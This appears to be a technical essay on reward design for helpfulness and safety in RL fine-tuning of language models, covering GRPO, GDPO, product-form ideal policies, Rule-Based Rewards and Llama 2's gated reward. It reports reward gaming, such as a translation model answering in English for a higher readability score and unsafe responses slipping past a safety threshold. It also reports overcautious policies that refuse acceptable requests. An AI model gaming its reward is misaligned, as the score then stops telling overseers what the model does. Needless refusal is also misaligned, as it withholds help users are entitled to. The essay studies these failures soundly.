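Their translation experiment rewarded a small Llama model for accurate and easily readable Japanese, and readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so the accuracy reward had little effect on the policy even though it was in the sum throughout. In one example, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, both scores rose slightly, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO.

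Liu, Dong and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must pick the right software function and fill in its inputs. One reward checked the output's format and the other its correctness. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, versus 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without its division reached 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format.

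In the mathematics experiments, models earned reward for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest gain over GRPO was 6.3 percentage points, for a small DeepSeek model on the AIME competition problems. GDPO's 29.4% was slightly below the 29.8% the model had scored before training, when over 90% of its answers were too long. GRPO lowered accuracy while shortening the answers, and GDPO's gain came from avoiding that loss.

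With both methods, the policy learned the easy length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness suffered as a result. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, so Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only to correct answers, which is a kind of gate.

Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards for writing code, and He and colleagues reran the tool-calling task. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the question here because it used separate reward models for usefulness and harmlessness.

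| Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Liu, Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
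| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Usefulness and harmlessness (average score), Liu, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.43 | 5.60 |

GDPO sometimes does better than GRPO and seldom does worse. If GRPO's normalization removed most of the information in the reward components, the improvement from GDPO should be larger and more consistent.

He and colleagues suggest one reason why the gain is uneven. Policies learn some rewards sooner than others, and once a reward is nearly at its maximum, the remaining small differences are mostly noise. In one of their examples, normalising each reward separately turns differences of ±0.05 on a mastered reward into ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 from a reward the policy is still learning. Under GRPO this noise usually stays small, but they also construct a case where the noise exactly cancels the only sign of progress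 on the other reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues blame cancellation. They found that responses with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on the other stayed common throughout helpfulness and safety training, but soon became rare on some tool-calling runs. Their method drops such responses from the update. In its strict form, it would remove three of the four pyrotechnics responses and keep only the general guidance. The method raised the average score to 5.81 on the Llama model and 5.70 on the Qwen model. It also prevents the policy from ever training on responses that are good by one measure and bad by the other, which are the clearest evidence that there are two measures.

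### Clipping and separate critics

The clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't respect addition either. Write ρ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the response, A for the advantage and ε for the clipping limit. The objective is then:

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

The gradient becomes zero once ρ exceeds 1 + ε if the combined advantage A is positive, or once ρ drops below 1 − ε if A is negative.

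Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, and ε is 0.2. Earlier steps on the same batch have raised a token's probability by 25%, so ρ is 1.25. The combined advantage is +0.5 and ρ is above the upper limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. If each reward had its own clipped objective, the helpfulness gradient would still be zero, but the safety gradient would lower the token's probability, using the full advantage of −0.5. *ORPG* (2026) keeps the objectives separate in this way and combines their gradients afterwards. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the components add up as before.

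Giving each objective its own critic (a value function like PPO's) keeps the objectives apart in the critics, but these are separate networks from the policy. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) used separate critics to train simulated human figures to do two things at once, such as walking while aiming. It standardised each objective's advantages and then added them with fixed weights. The paper shows that this amounts to a single update with one combined number, in which each objective's effective weight depends on how much its advantages vary. Without standardisation, the predictions of perfect critics would add up to those of one critic for the whole reward.

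A developer can avoid combining rewards into a single number when they apply to different text. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a model describe an image, reason about it and give an answer. In a second pass, the model had to answer from its own description without seeing the image, which tested whether the description was complete. Each pass had its own advantages, log-probabilities and KL penalty, and the gradients were combined only at the end. Helpfulness and safety rewards usually judge the same whole response, so developers can't normally separate them this way.

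### When components pull in opposite directions

Gradient interference occurs when a step that improves one component worsens another, because their gradients change shared parameters in opposite directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

In the two-parameter example, the first gradients were (0.25, 0.125) and (−0.25, −0.25). They were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.95, yet training still stored the two components in separate parameters. Interference on a single step is therefore weak evidence of what the trained policy stores. Interference causes permanent loss when the policy cannot tell the cases apart. With θ0 alone, the combined reward for complying would average zero over all prompts, so the two components' gradients would cancel on every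 step and the policy would stay at a 50% chance of complying on every prompt.

Some methods edit the gradients before adding them. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes a model for a user's task while protecting its safety, checks whether the two gradients conflict. If they do, it picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. On the first step of the example, correcting the helpfulness gradient changes it to (0.0625, −0.0625), and the total becomes (−0.1875, −0.3125). Correcting the safety gradient instead gives a total of (0.3, 0.025). Neither is close to the plain sum of (0, −0.125), and a policy trained this way would not in general settle at 1 and −2. Methods like this reduce conflict, but the total is no longer the sum of the components' original gradients.

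It is unclear how much interference occurs in real training. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, then compared the total parameter changes from each run. The cosine similarities were around 0.00001, about what you would expect from two random directions in a space that large. With supervised fine-tuning, they were around 0.1 or more. The difference is partly because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, which cancels any direction shared by all the responses to a prompt.

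This supports separate traces, but it concerns different tasks with different prompts. Helpfulness and safety often score the same responses, and their gradients are then weighted sums of the same vectors, with different weights. If the four pyrotechnics responses had log-probability gradients of equal length and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two components' gradients would be −0.80. On a request for a poem, where every response is equally safe, safety would contribute no gradient and couldn't interfere with the helpfulness gradient.

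*CORD* (2026) reports opposed gradients in 48.2% of 2,741 small training batches for a shopping agent that learned from a reward and a stronger model's outputs at the same time. That is close to the 50% expected of two unrelated directions, so the strength of the opposition matters more than how often it occurs.

Conflict may also vary across the network. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text. A head scored high if its safety and general-ability gradients opposed each other and if switching it off hurt general ability more than refusals. They then gave three models supervised safety training, changing only the highest-scoring quarter of heads or only the lowest-scoring quarter.

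On Llama 3.1 8B, average general ability fell from 66.1% to 56.0% with the high-conflict heads and to 61.3% with the low-conflict heads, while safety ended at about 92% in both cases. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5 7B, where general ability was 54.8% with the high-conflict heads and 73.3% with the low-conflict heads, which also gave better safety. On Mistral 7B, the low-conflict heads protected general ability but gave less safety, 65.1% compared with 70.2% for the high-conflict heads. The score combines gradient conflict with each head's importance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conflict, and supervised training may behave differently from reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that safety training can change some parts of a network without disturbing much else, and that a safety component located in those parts would be easier to separate from the rest.

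## Why a summed reward gives a policy that can be split in many ways

The policy gradient describes single steps of training, and the closed-form solution describes the policy those steps lead to. For a summed reward, this ideal policy is a product of two policies, one for each component. That is the best mathematical case for saying that a policy inherits its reward's components, but the same policy is also the product of infinitely many other pairs of policies.

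### The ideal policy as a product

Let p_h be the ideal policy for helpfulness alone and p_s the ideal policy for safety alone, both with the same reference policy and β. The closed-form solution makes p_h proportional to π_ref · exp(r_h/β) and p_s proportional to π_ref · exp(r_s/β).

The ideal policy for the sum is proportional to π_ref · exp((r_h + r_s)/β), and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Multiplying p_h by p_s supplies both exponentials but counts the reference policy twice, so one division by it is needed:

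π*(y|x) ∝ p_h(y|x) · p_s(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The table applies this to the four pyrotechnics responses, with β = 0.3 and invented reference probabilities.

| Response | Reference | Helpfulness alone | Safety alone | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations | 40% | 63% | 6% | 16% |
| Some of the figures, with warnings | 30% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Safety standards and general guidance | 20% | 12% | 55% | 61% |
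| Bare refusal | 10% | 1% | 28% | 6% |

The general guidance does better under the sum than under either reward alone, because every other response does badly on at least one score.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the reward weights add up to one. The ideal policy is then proportional to p_h^w · p_s^(1−w), a weighted geometric mean of the two policies. The reference policy drops out of the formula because their product already includes it exactly once. Setting both weights to one half has the same effect as doubling β in the plain sum, so the general guidance would fall from 61% to 38%.

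The product form guarantees tracking, the weakest sense of inheritance. If two responses are equally helpful, the helpfulness terms cancel, and the safer one's odds over the other are its reference odds multiplied by exp(Δr_s/β), where Δr_s is how much higher its safety score is. Someone who had p_s could also divide π* by it and recover exactly p_h.

Shi and colleagues tried something close to this division. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons of which response was better and another on which was safer, then combined the copies' outputs with a negative weight on the safer one. As that weight went from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model eventually recommended ways to burn down a house, although neither copy had been trained to be harmful. Safety training had changed the model's probabilities in a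 way that captured enough of the safety reward for a negative weight to reverse its effect. But the experiment needed a separately trained safety policy, which a developer who trains only on the sum doesn't have.

### Other splits of the same policy

Take any function f of the prompt and response, add it to helpfulness and subtract it from safety. The total is unchanged:

(r_h + f) + (r_s − f) = r_h + r_s

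Adding f to the helpfulness score and subtracting it from the safety score changes the factors to p_h · exp(f/β) and p_s · exp(−f/β), but their product stays the same. Suppose f is 0.5 for the bare refusal and zero for the other responses. The refusal's helpfulness score rises to 0.6 and its safety score drops to 0.5. A policy trained on the new safety score alone would refuse 7% of the time instead of 28%, and one trained on the new helpfulness score alone would refuse about 6% of the time instead of 1%. The policy trained on the sum still refuses 6% of the time, and its probabilities are equally consistent with both pairs of scores.

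Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that any reward has infinitely many such splits, including trivial ones that divide it into equal shares or put everything into one part. They prefer splits whose parts an agent can collect separately, so that pursuing one part earns little of the others. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, their method, when set to find four parts, gave one part per corner, although some runs put several corners into the same part. This criterion wouldn't reliably recover helpfulness and safety, because a response like the general guidance earns a lot of both.

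The ideal policy also only partly determines the total reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that two rewards give the same ideal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The ideal policy can therefore reflect that some replies to a weapons question are better than others, but not that weapons questions are worse than requests for poems. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same number also leaves the ideal policy unchanged.

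Rafailov and colleagues show that the earlier formula for working out a reward from a policy, β · log(π/π_ref), gives a reward for any policy that assigns some probability to every response the reference policy could write. This includes a policy whose probabilities are random. So finding a reward that fits a policy is no evidence that training used that reward.

### When the features settle the split

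More can be said if each component depends on its own feature. Suppose helpfulness depends only on a feature u and safety only on a feature v, so that the total is a(u) + b(v). If another pair of functions, a′ and b′, gives the same totals, then:

a(u) − a′(u) = b′(v) − b(v)

If u changes while v stays fixed, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. The two versions of helpfulness therefore differ only by a constant, and so do the two versions of safety. This argument requires u and v to vary independently among the responses.

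For example, suppose a clear explanation adds 0.4 to the helpfulness reward, dangerous figures subtract 0.6 from the safety reward, and each effect is the same whether or not the other is present. Someone who knew β and the reference policy could calculate both numbers from the policy's probabilities. But if every clear response contained dangerous figures and no unclear one did, they could calculate only the net difference of 0.2.

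Even if the features are independent, the two scores can't be recovered from the policy when one feature affects both. In the pyrotechnics case, the user asked for the figures, so including them should raise helpfulness as well as lower safety. If they add 0.3 to helpfulness and take 0.9 off safety, the net effect is −0.6, and the ideal policy is the same as if they lowered safety by 0.6 and had no effect on helpfulness. Real helpfulness and safety scores share the most features where they conflict, which is also where a developer would most want to tell them apart.

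### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, several rewards often fit the data equally well.

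Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. They study agents that earn a bonus, with strength λ, for keeping their actions random. For any choice of a function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits:

reward(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future rewards. When a whole response is one action that ends the episode, the last term disappears, leaving a log-probability plus a number for each prompt. This is the same ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues found.

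Cao and colleagues explain their result by counting. The probabilities of the k actions in a state add up to one, so only k − 1 of them are independent, which is too few to determine k unknown rewards. The shortfall is larger for reward components. Four responses have three independent probabilities, which fix the three independent differences in total reward between them. Two components have six such differences, which leaves three free to vary.

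Cao and colleagues prove that seeing the optimal policies for one reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. This recovers the summed reward but not its components. Recovering the components requires policies trained on different mixtures of them. For example, if a developer trains a second policy with double the weight on safety, then β times the logarithm of the ratio of the second policy's probability to the first's equals the safety score, up to a constant for each prompt, because the helpfulness score and the reference policy cancel.

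These results assume that the policy spreads its probability across responses widely enough to measure. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic policy shows which action is best but not by how much. With β at 0.001, as Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 in reward would multiply a response's odds by exp(100), or about 10^43, and no feasible sample of responses would distinguish that lead from one of 0.2.

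### Whole responses and single tokens

The product form holds for the probabilities of complete responses, but a language model produces one token at a time. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of p_h and p_s and dividing by those of π_ref does not generally give the next-token probabilities of π*.

Suppose p_h, p_s and the reference policy all begin a response with "Licensed displays" half the time and "The circuit" half the time. After "Licensed displays", they all continue in the same way. After "The circuit", p_h gives the figures 90% of the time, p_s 10% and the reference policy 50%. A token-by-token product keeps both openings at 50%. In the product over whole responses, the continuations of "The circuit" have a total weight of 2 × (0.9 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0.36, compared with 1 for those of "Licensed displays". The ideal policy therefore starts with "Licensed displays" about 74% of the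 time, favoring the opening after which p_h and p_s agree.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a real model in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the whole-string product had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The token-by-token product had a correlation of 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

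The mismatch was already known in robotics. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) derives the exact correction for combining two policies step by step, which depends on how far they will diverge later. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves that the loss from omitting the correction is small when the two policies agree or are indifferent to each other's choices. The paper also combines a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. In ten attempts each, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks three times, the avoidance policy never stacked them, and the combined policy stacked them without hitting the obstacle every time. Stacking and avoidance are compatible for most of the arm's path. On a harmful request, helpfulness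 and safety call for different responses from the start, so the correction should matter more.

A network that reached the ideal policy would therefore have to do more than store two sets of next-token probabilities and multiply them. It doesn't have to store the two factors, as the earlier example of a policy with two independent logits shows. Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging the separate policies' parameters, whatever the weights, doesn't always give the ideal policy for a weighted sum of rewards, so a product of probabilities doesn't imply a sum of parts inside the network.

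Limited capacity adds more ambiguity. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policies that, like any real language model, can't express every possible set of probabilities. Near the starting policy, all the rewards that satisfy one system of linear equations lead to the same trained parameters. A model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so many rewards satisfy the system, including some that differ by more than a constant for each prompt.

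### Keeping the factors apart by design

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds the factors into the model so that they don't have to emerge during training. Its method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy for responses that fail on any reward. These policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix, a set of numbers given to the model alongside the prompt. At each token, PRISM adds up the positive policies' logits (the raw scores behind next-token probabilities) using chosen weights, subtracts a share of the negative policy's logits, and samples from the result. Training a positive policy updates both its prefix and the shared model, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix.

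On helpfulness and safety, they compared PRISM with GRPO on the summed reward, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test prompts | GRPO, usefulness | PRISM, usefulness | GRPO, harmlessness | PRISM, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

PRISM is slightly ahead on every measure, but the same reward models appear to have supplied both the training signal and the scores. GDPO and a version of GRPO that multiplies the rewards scored almost the same as the summed reward.

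Most of PRISM's advantage over GRPO on the summed reward must come from parts of its design other than the separate positive policies. On a tool-calling benchmark, PRISM got 36.2% of answers right by a strict standard, compared with 27.8% for GRPO, and it still got 34.4% when Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one. PRISM also applies the product token by token without Hunt and colleagues' correction. Training on responses from the combined policy may make up for some of the resulting error. Accuracy fell to 34.6% when each policy generated its own responses.

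A user can change PRISM's weights after training. In the tool-calling tests, raising the weight on correctness, format or length gave the best result on that measure. In one example, however, favouring format produced a well-formed call to the wrong function, which looked up film times when the user had asked to buy tickets. Liang and colleagues report no such test for helpfulness and safety, so it is unknown whether raising the safety policy's weight would affect helpfulness. A developer can switch off PRISM's prefixes, so they are candidates for separable mechanisms, but both rewards still train the network the prefixes share.

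### A sum in practice: Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are a sum designed for a chatbot that a developer retrains whenever its safety policy changes. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests among them. They add a safety score built from simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language":

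total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a number describing the response, usually the probability that a language model grader assigns to one of these statements being true, and each w is a weight. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy would have one factor for the helpfulness model and one for every rule.

Mu and colleagues chose the weights so that the total would rank responses correctly. When the model should refuse a request, a polite refusal has to score at least one point higher than a judgmental one, which has to score at least one point higher than compliance. Since only the total matters, the rules make up for whatever the helpfulness model's ranking lacks. If a different helpfulness model scored every refusal two points higher, the fitting procedure could lower the weight on refusing by two points and get the same totals. This shift is an example of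 the function f from earlier, which is added to one part of the reward and subtracted from the other.

The same rules can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the reward model they are added to. They made the policy safer when added to the helpfulness-only model. Another reward model was trained with human safety ratings, which made its policy overcautious, and adding the rules to that model cut unnecessary refusals by 16%.

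Some changes to the weights can't affect the policy. The rules sort each response into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable", with probabilities that add up to one. Raising every class weight by a point would therefore add a point to every response's reward, so the optimal policy would stay the same.

In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the three main policies compared as follows:

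| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Comparison with the helpfulness-only policy shows roughly what the safety component added. In this evaluation the gain from the rules was under four points, but on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the share of safe responses rose from 69% to 96%. Part of that rise came from examples of ideal responses, which the policy trained with rules had also learned from. A policy given the examples but not the rules improved less.

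Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone also made the policy safer than it had been after supervised training. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness. The safety score, in turn, partly rewards helpfulness. Its rules reward declining without judgment when a request calls for a flat refusal, but when a request is acceptable, they reward a complete and accurate answer, which is what the helpfulness model is supposed to measure.

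## Gated rewards in Llama 2 and later systems

A summed reward counts helpfulness and safety on every response, whereas a gated reward can leave out one of these scores, depending on the prompt or on the other score. By choosing the gate, the developer decides in advance how to resolve part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety, and the policy can store different quantities from those it would store under a summed reward.

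### Llama 2's rule

Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, is the best-documented early example. Meta trained two reward models, each scoring a response between 0 and 1, and tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw an unsafe response. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, define the combined reward as:

- the safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15
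- the helpfulness score otherwise

Meta then applies the logit, log(R/(1 − R)), which turns a score of 0.5 into 0, 0.95 into +2.94 and 0.05 into −2.94. Next it whitens the results, which normally means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Finally it subtracts a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Whitening changes the effect of a given β. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2, whitening halves every difference in reward, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β.

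On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the safety model scored below 0.15 were unsafe (the threshold's precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low (its recall). A higher threshold would have caught more of them. In a separate test, the safety model scored 90% of unsafe responses below 0.5.

Touvron and colleagues report the safety and helpfulness scores for several answers to a user who wants spicy jokes for a comedy roast. They don't say whether this prompt was tagged as a safety prompt, so the table shows the gated reward with and without the tag, before whitening.

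| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, with a request not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Insults, with a reminder that they are jokes | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.52 | +0.66 |
| An objection, then some mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | +2.31 | −0.08 |
| A refusal, with advice on gentler humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | +2.75 | −0.36 |

The refusal gets the highest reward if the prompt is tagged. If it isn't, the second set of insults does, because its safety score just passes the threshold.

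### What the gate leaves in the policy

On a tagged prompt, the ideal policy is the one that safety alone would produce. Helpfulness has no effect, so two equally safe responses keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy. In the pyrotechnics example, the ideal policy for the sum gave a bare refusal 6% of the time, and the ideal policy for safety alone gave one 28% of the time. If that prompt were tagged, the ideal policy for a gate applied to the same scores would also give a bare refusal 28% of the time.

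On an untagged prompt, the ideal policy follows the helpfulness reward among responses that pass the threshold and the safety reward among those that fail. Under a summed reward, the ideal policy is instead a product of two policies that both apply to every response.

The earlier example with harmless and harmful prompts shows how this affects what a policy stores. Complying earned 1 for helpfulness on every prompt and −2 for safety on harmful ones. Suppose all the harmful prompts have tags, and leave out the threshold, the logit and whitening. Compliance with harmful prompts ends at 12%, compared with 27% under the sum, and the parameters end up as follows:

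| Parameter | Trained on the sum | Trained on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design: θ0, used on all prompts | +1 | +1 |
| Shared design: θ1, added on harmful prompts | −2 | −3 |
| Separate design: logit for harmless prompts | +1 | +1 |
| Separate design: logit for harmful prompts | −1 | −2 |

With the summed reward, the shared design stored the safety score of −2 in θ1, while the separate design stored only a total. With the gated reward, the separate design has one logit equal to the helpfulness score and another equal to the safety score, so setting the second to zero removes exactly what the policy learned from the safety reward. In the shared design, θ1 must both offset the helpfulness that θ0 carries over from harmless prompts and add the safety score, so it ends at −3, which is neither score.

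The gate also removes much of the ambiguity that a sum leaves. Moving an amount from a response's safety score to its helpfulness score leaves a summed reward unchanged but changes a gated one, because the gate uses only one of the two scores. Someone who knew the gating rule, the tags, β and the reference policy could therefore work out the safety scores on tagged prompts from the trained policy, up to a constant for each prompt. They would learn nothing about helpfulness on those prompts, or about how the policy should weigh the two scores where both matter.

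The policy never receives the tag, which exists only in Meta's dataset. It can approach the ideal case split only by inferring from the prompt's text which case applies, and it can use any cue that coincides with the tag in training. Annotators wrote Meta's adversarial prompts to provoke unsafe behaviour, so those prompts probably differ from ordinary ones in wording as well as in harmfulness.

OpenAI trained o3 to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, and Yuan and colleagues show that its detection of intent can be fragile. The model answered the pyrotechnics question in full but refused when the user asked how to light a pyrogen "at a distance" and then requested the same figures. Its refusals depended on the phrasing, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

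Some later systems reward detection directly. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, as Llama 2 does. On harmful prompts it adds a term for sentences in the model's written reasoning that recognise the danger. The term is larger the earlier the first such sentence comes, and zero if there isn't one.

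*AUDITPLAN* (2026) has the model write a plan before its answer. A safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong, so a model can't do well by refusing everything without identifying the threat. An unsafe answer with a wrong plan earns 0, which is more than a safe answer with a wrong plan earns, though separate safety terms in the full reward can correct this. Both methods give the policy an incentive to write down the right feature, but it could still do so and choose its answer based on some other cue.

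### Either side of the threshold

On untagged prompts, a tiny change in the safety score can cause a large jump in the reward. These invented scores show the reward before whitening:

| Safety | Helpfulness | Score that counts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | any | Safety | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.70 | Helpfulness | +0.85 |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | Helpfulness | −2.94 |

Raising a response's safety score by 0.02 adds 2.66 to the reward if the response is helpful but subtracts 1.13 if it is unhelpful.

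The last row would be the same with a safety score of 0.95. A curt refusal to a dangerous question that Meta failed to tag could therefore earn less than an unsafe answer. A failing response always scores below −1.73, the logit of 0.15, so this can happen only when the safe response has a helpfulness score under 0.15. Touvron and colleagues report helpfulness scores this low, 0.04 and 0.07, for two needless refusals.

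On untagged prompts, the reward does not depend on the safety score once that score is above the threshold. Raising the score from 0.16 to 0.9 therefore does not increase the reward unless the safer response is also more helpful. In the sense defined earlier, the ideal policy tracks safety on tagged prompts, but only up to the threshold on untagged ones.

Low recall makes this worse, because unsafe responses that pass the threshold are then scored on helpfulness. Suppose one response in ten is unsafe and the threshold misses 45% of those. Among 16 sampled responses, there is about a 52% chance that at least one unsafe response passes. It may well score highest, since the user has often asked for the dangerous details. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this failure when a system samples many responses, discards those that a safety classifier rejects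 and returns the highest-scoring one left. Even a strict classifier can miss some unsafe responses, and the system can then return one of them because it scores highest.

However, the 55% recall may not apply to untagged prompts. Meta measured it on its safety test set, where annotators had tried to provoke unsafe answers, and similar prompts in training would presumably have had tags.

### How much of Llama 2-Chat's behaviour the gate explains

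Llama 2-Chat is a less clean test of gating than its formula suggests, partly because its "helpfulness" and "safety" scores are not purely one or the other. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, mixed with data from its safety comparisons and open-source datasets. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% especially helped the safety model choose between two safe responses.

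The Llama 2 paper also tests how often each reward model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. The clearest pairs are those where annotators rated one response "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Safety model correct | Helpfulness model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, clearest pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
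| Helpfulness, clearest pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness model is nearly as good at judging safety as the safety model. It was right 71% of the time on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, whereas Bai and colleagues' reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness. Safety can therefore still influence the reward on an untagged prompt through the helpfulness score. If a policy trained only on untagged prompts avoided harm, that wouldn't show that it had learned from the safety model.

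The two scores still conflict. Touvron and colleagues plotted them against each other for responses to safety prompts, and found safe responses with low helpfulness scores and unsafe ones with high helpfulness scores. In one example, a user asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up. A full explanation scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so the gate would give it −1.32 if the prompt were tagged and +3.89 if it weren't. In another, the model refused to help a user sell customers cars that don't run, and the refusal scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. They picked both examples to illustrate the tension, so the examples don't show how common it is.

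Meta may also have introduced the gate late in training. It produced five successive versions of the model with RLHF. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and Meta fine-tunes the model on the best one. After that, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced.

Touvron and colleagues define the gate only in their account of PPO. For rejection sampling, they scored each sample with the "best reward model accessible at the time". They don't say whether that was the helpfulness model, the safety model or some combination of the two, so the gate may not have been used in the first four versions.

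Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers. The smaller models therefore learned to imitate the highest-scoring answers without receiving the scores. The KL settings cover all four model sizes, which suggests that each also had a PPO stage. That stage ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total.

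Meta had also trained the model on safe answers written by annotators. It noticed early on that the model generalised from these examples and often wrote more detailed safe responses than the average annotator. Meta also used context distillation. It put an instruction such as "You are a responsible and safe assistant" before an adversarial prompt, recorded the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Meta kept an answer only if it got a better safety score than the one the model gave without the instruction, so the score acted as a kind of gate on the training data.

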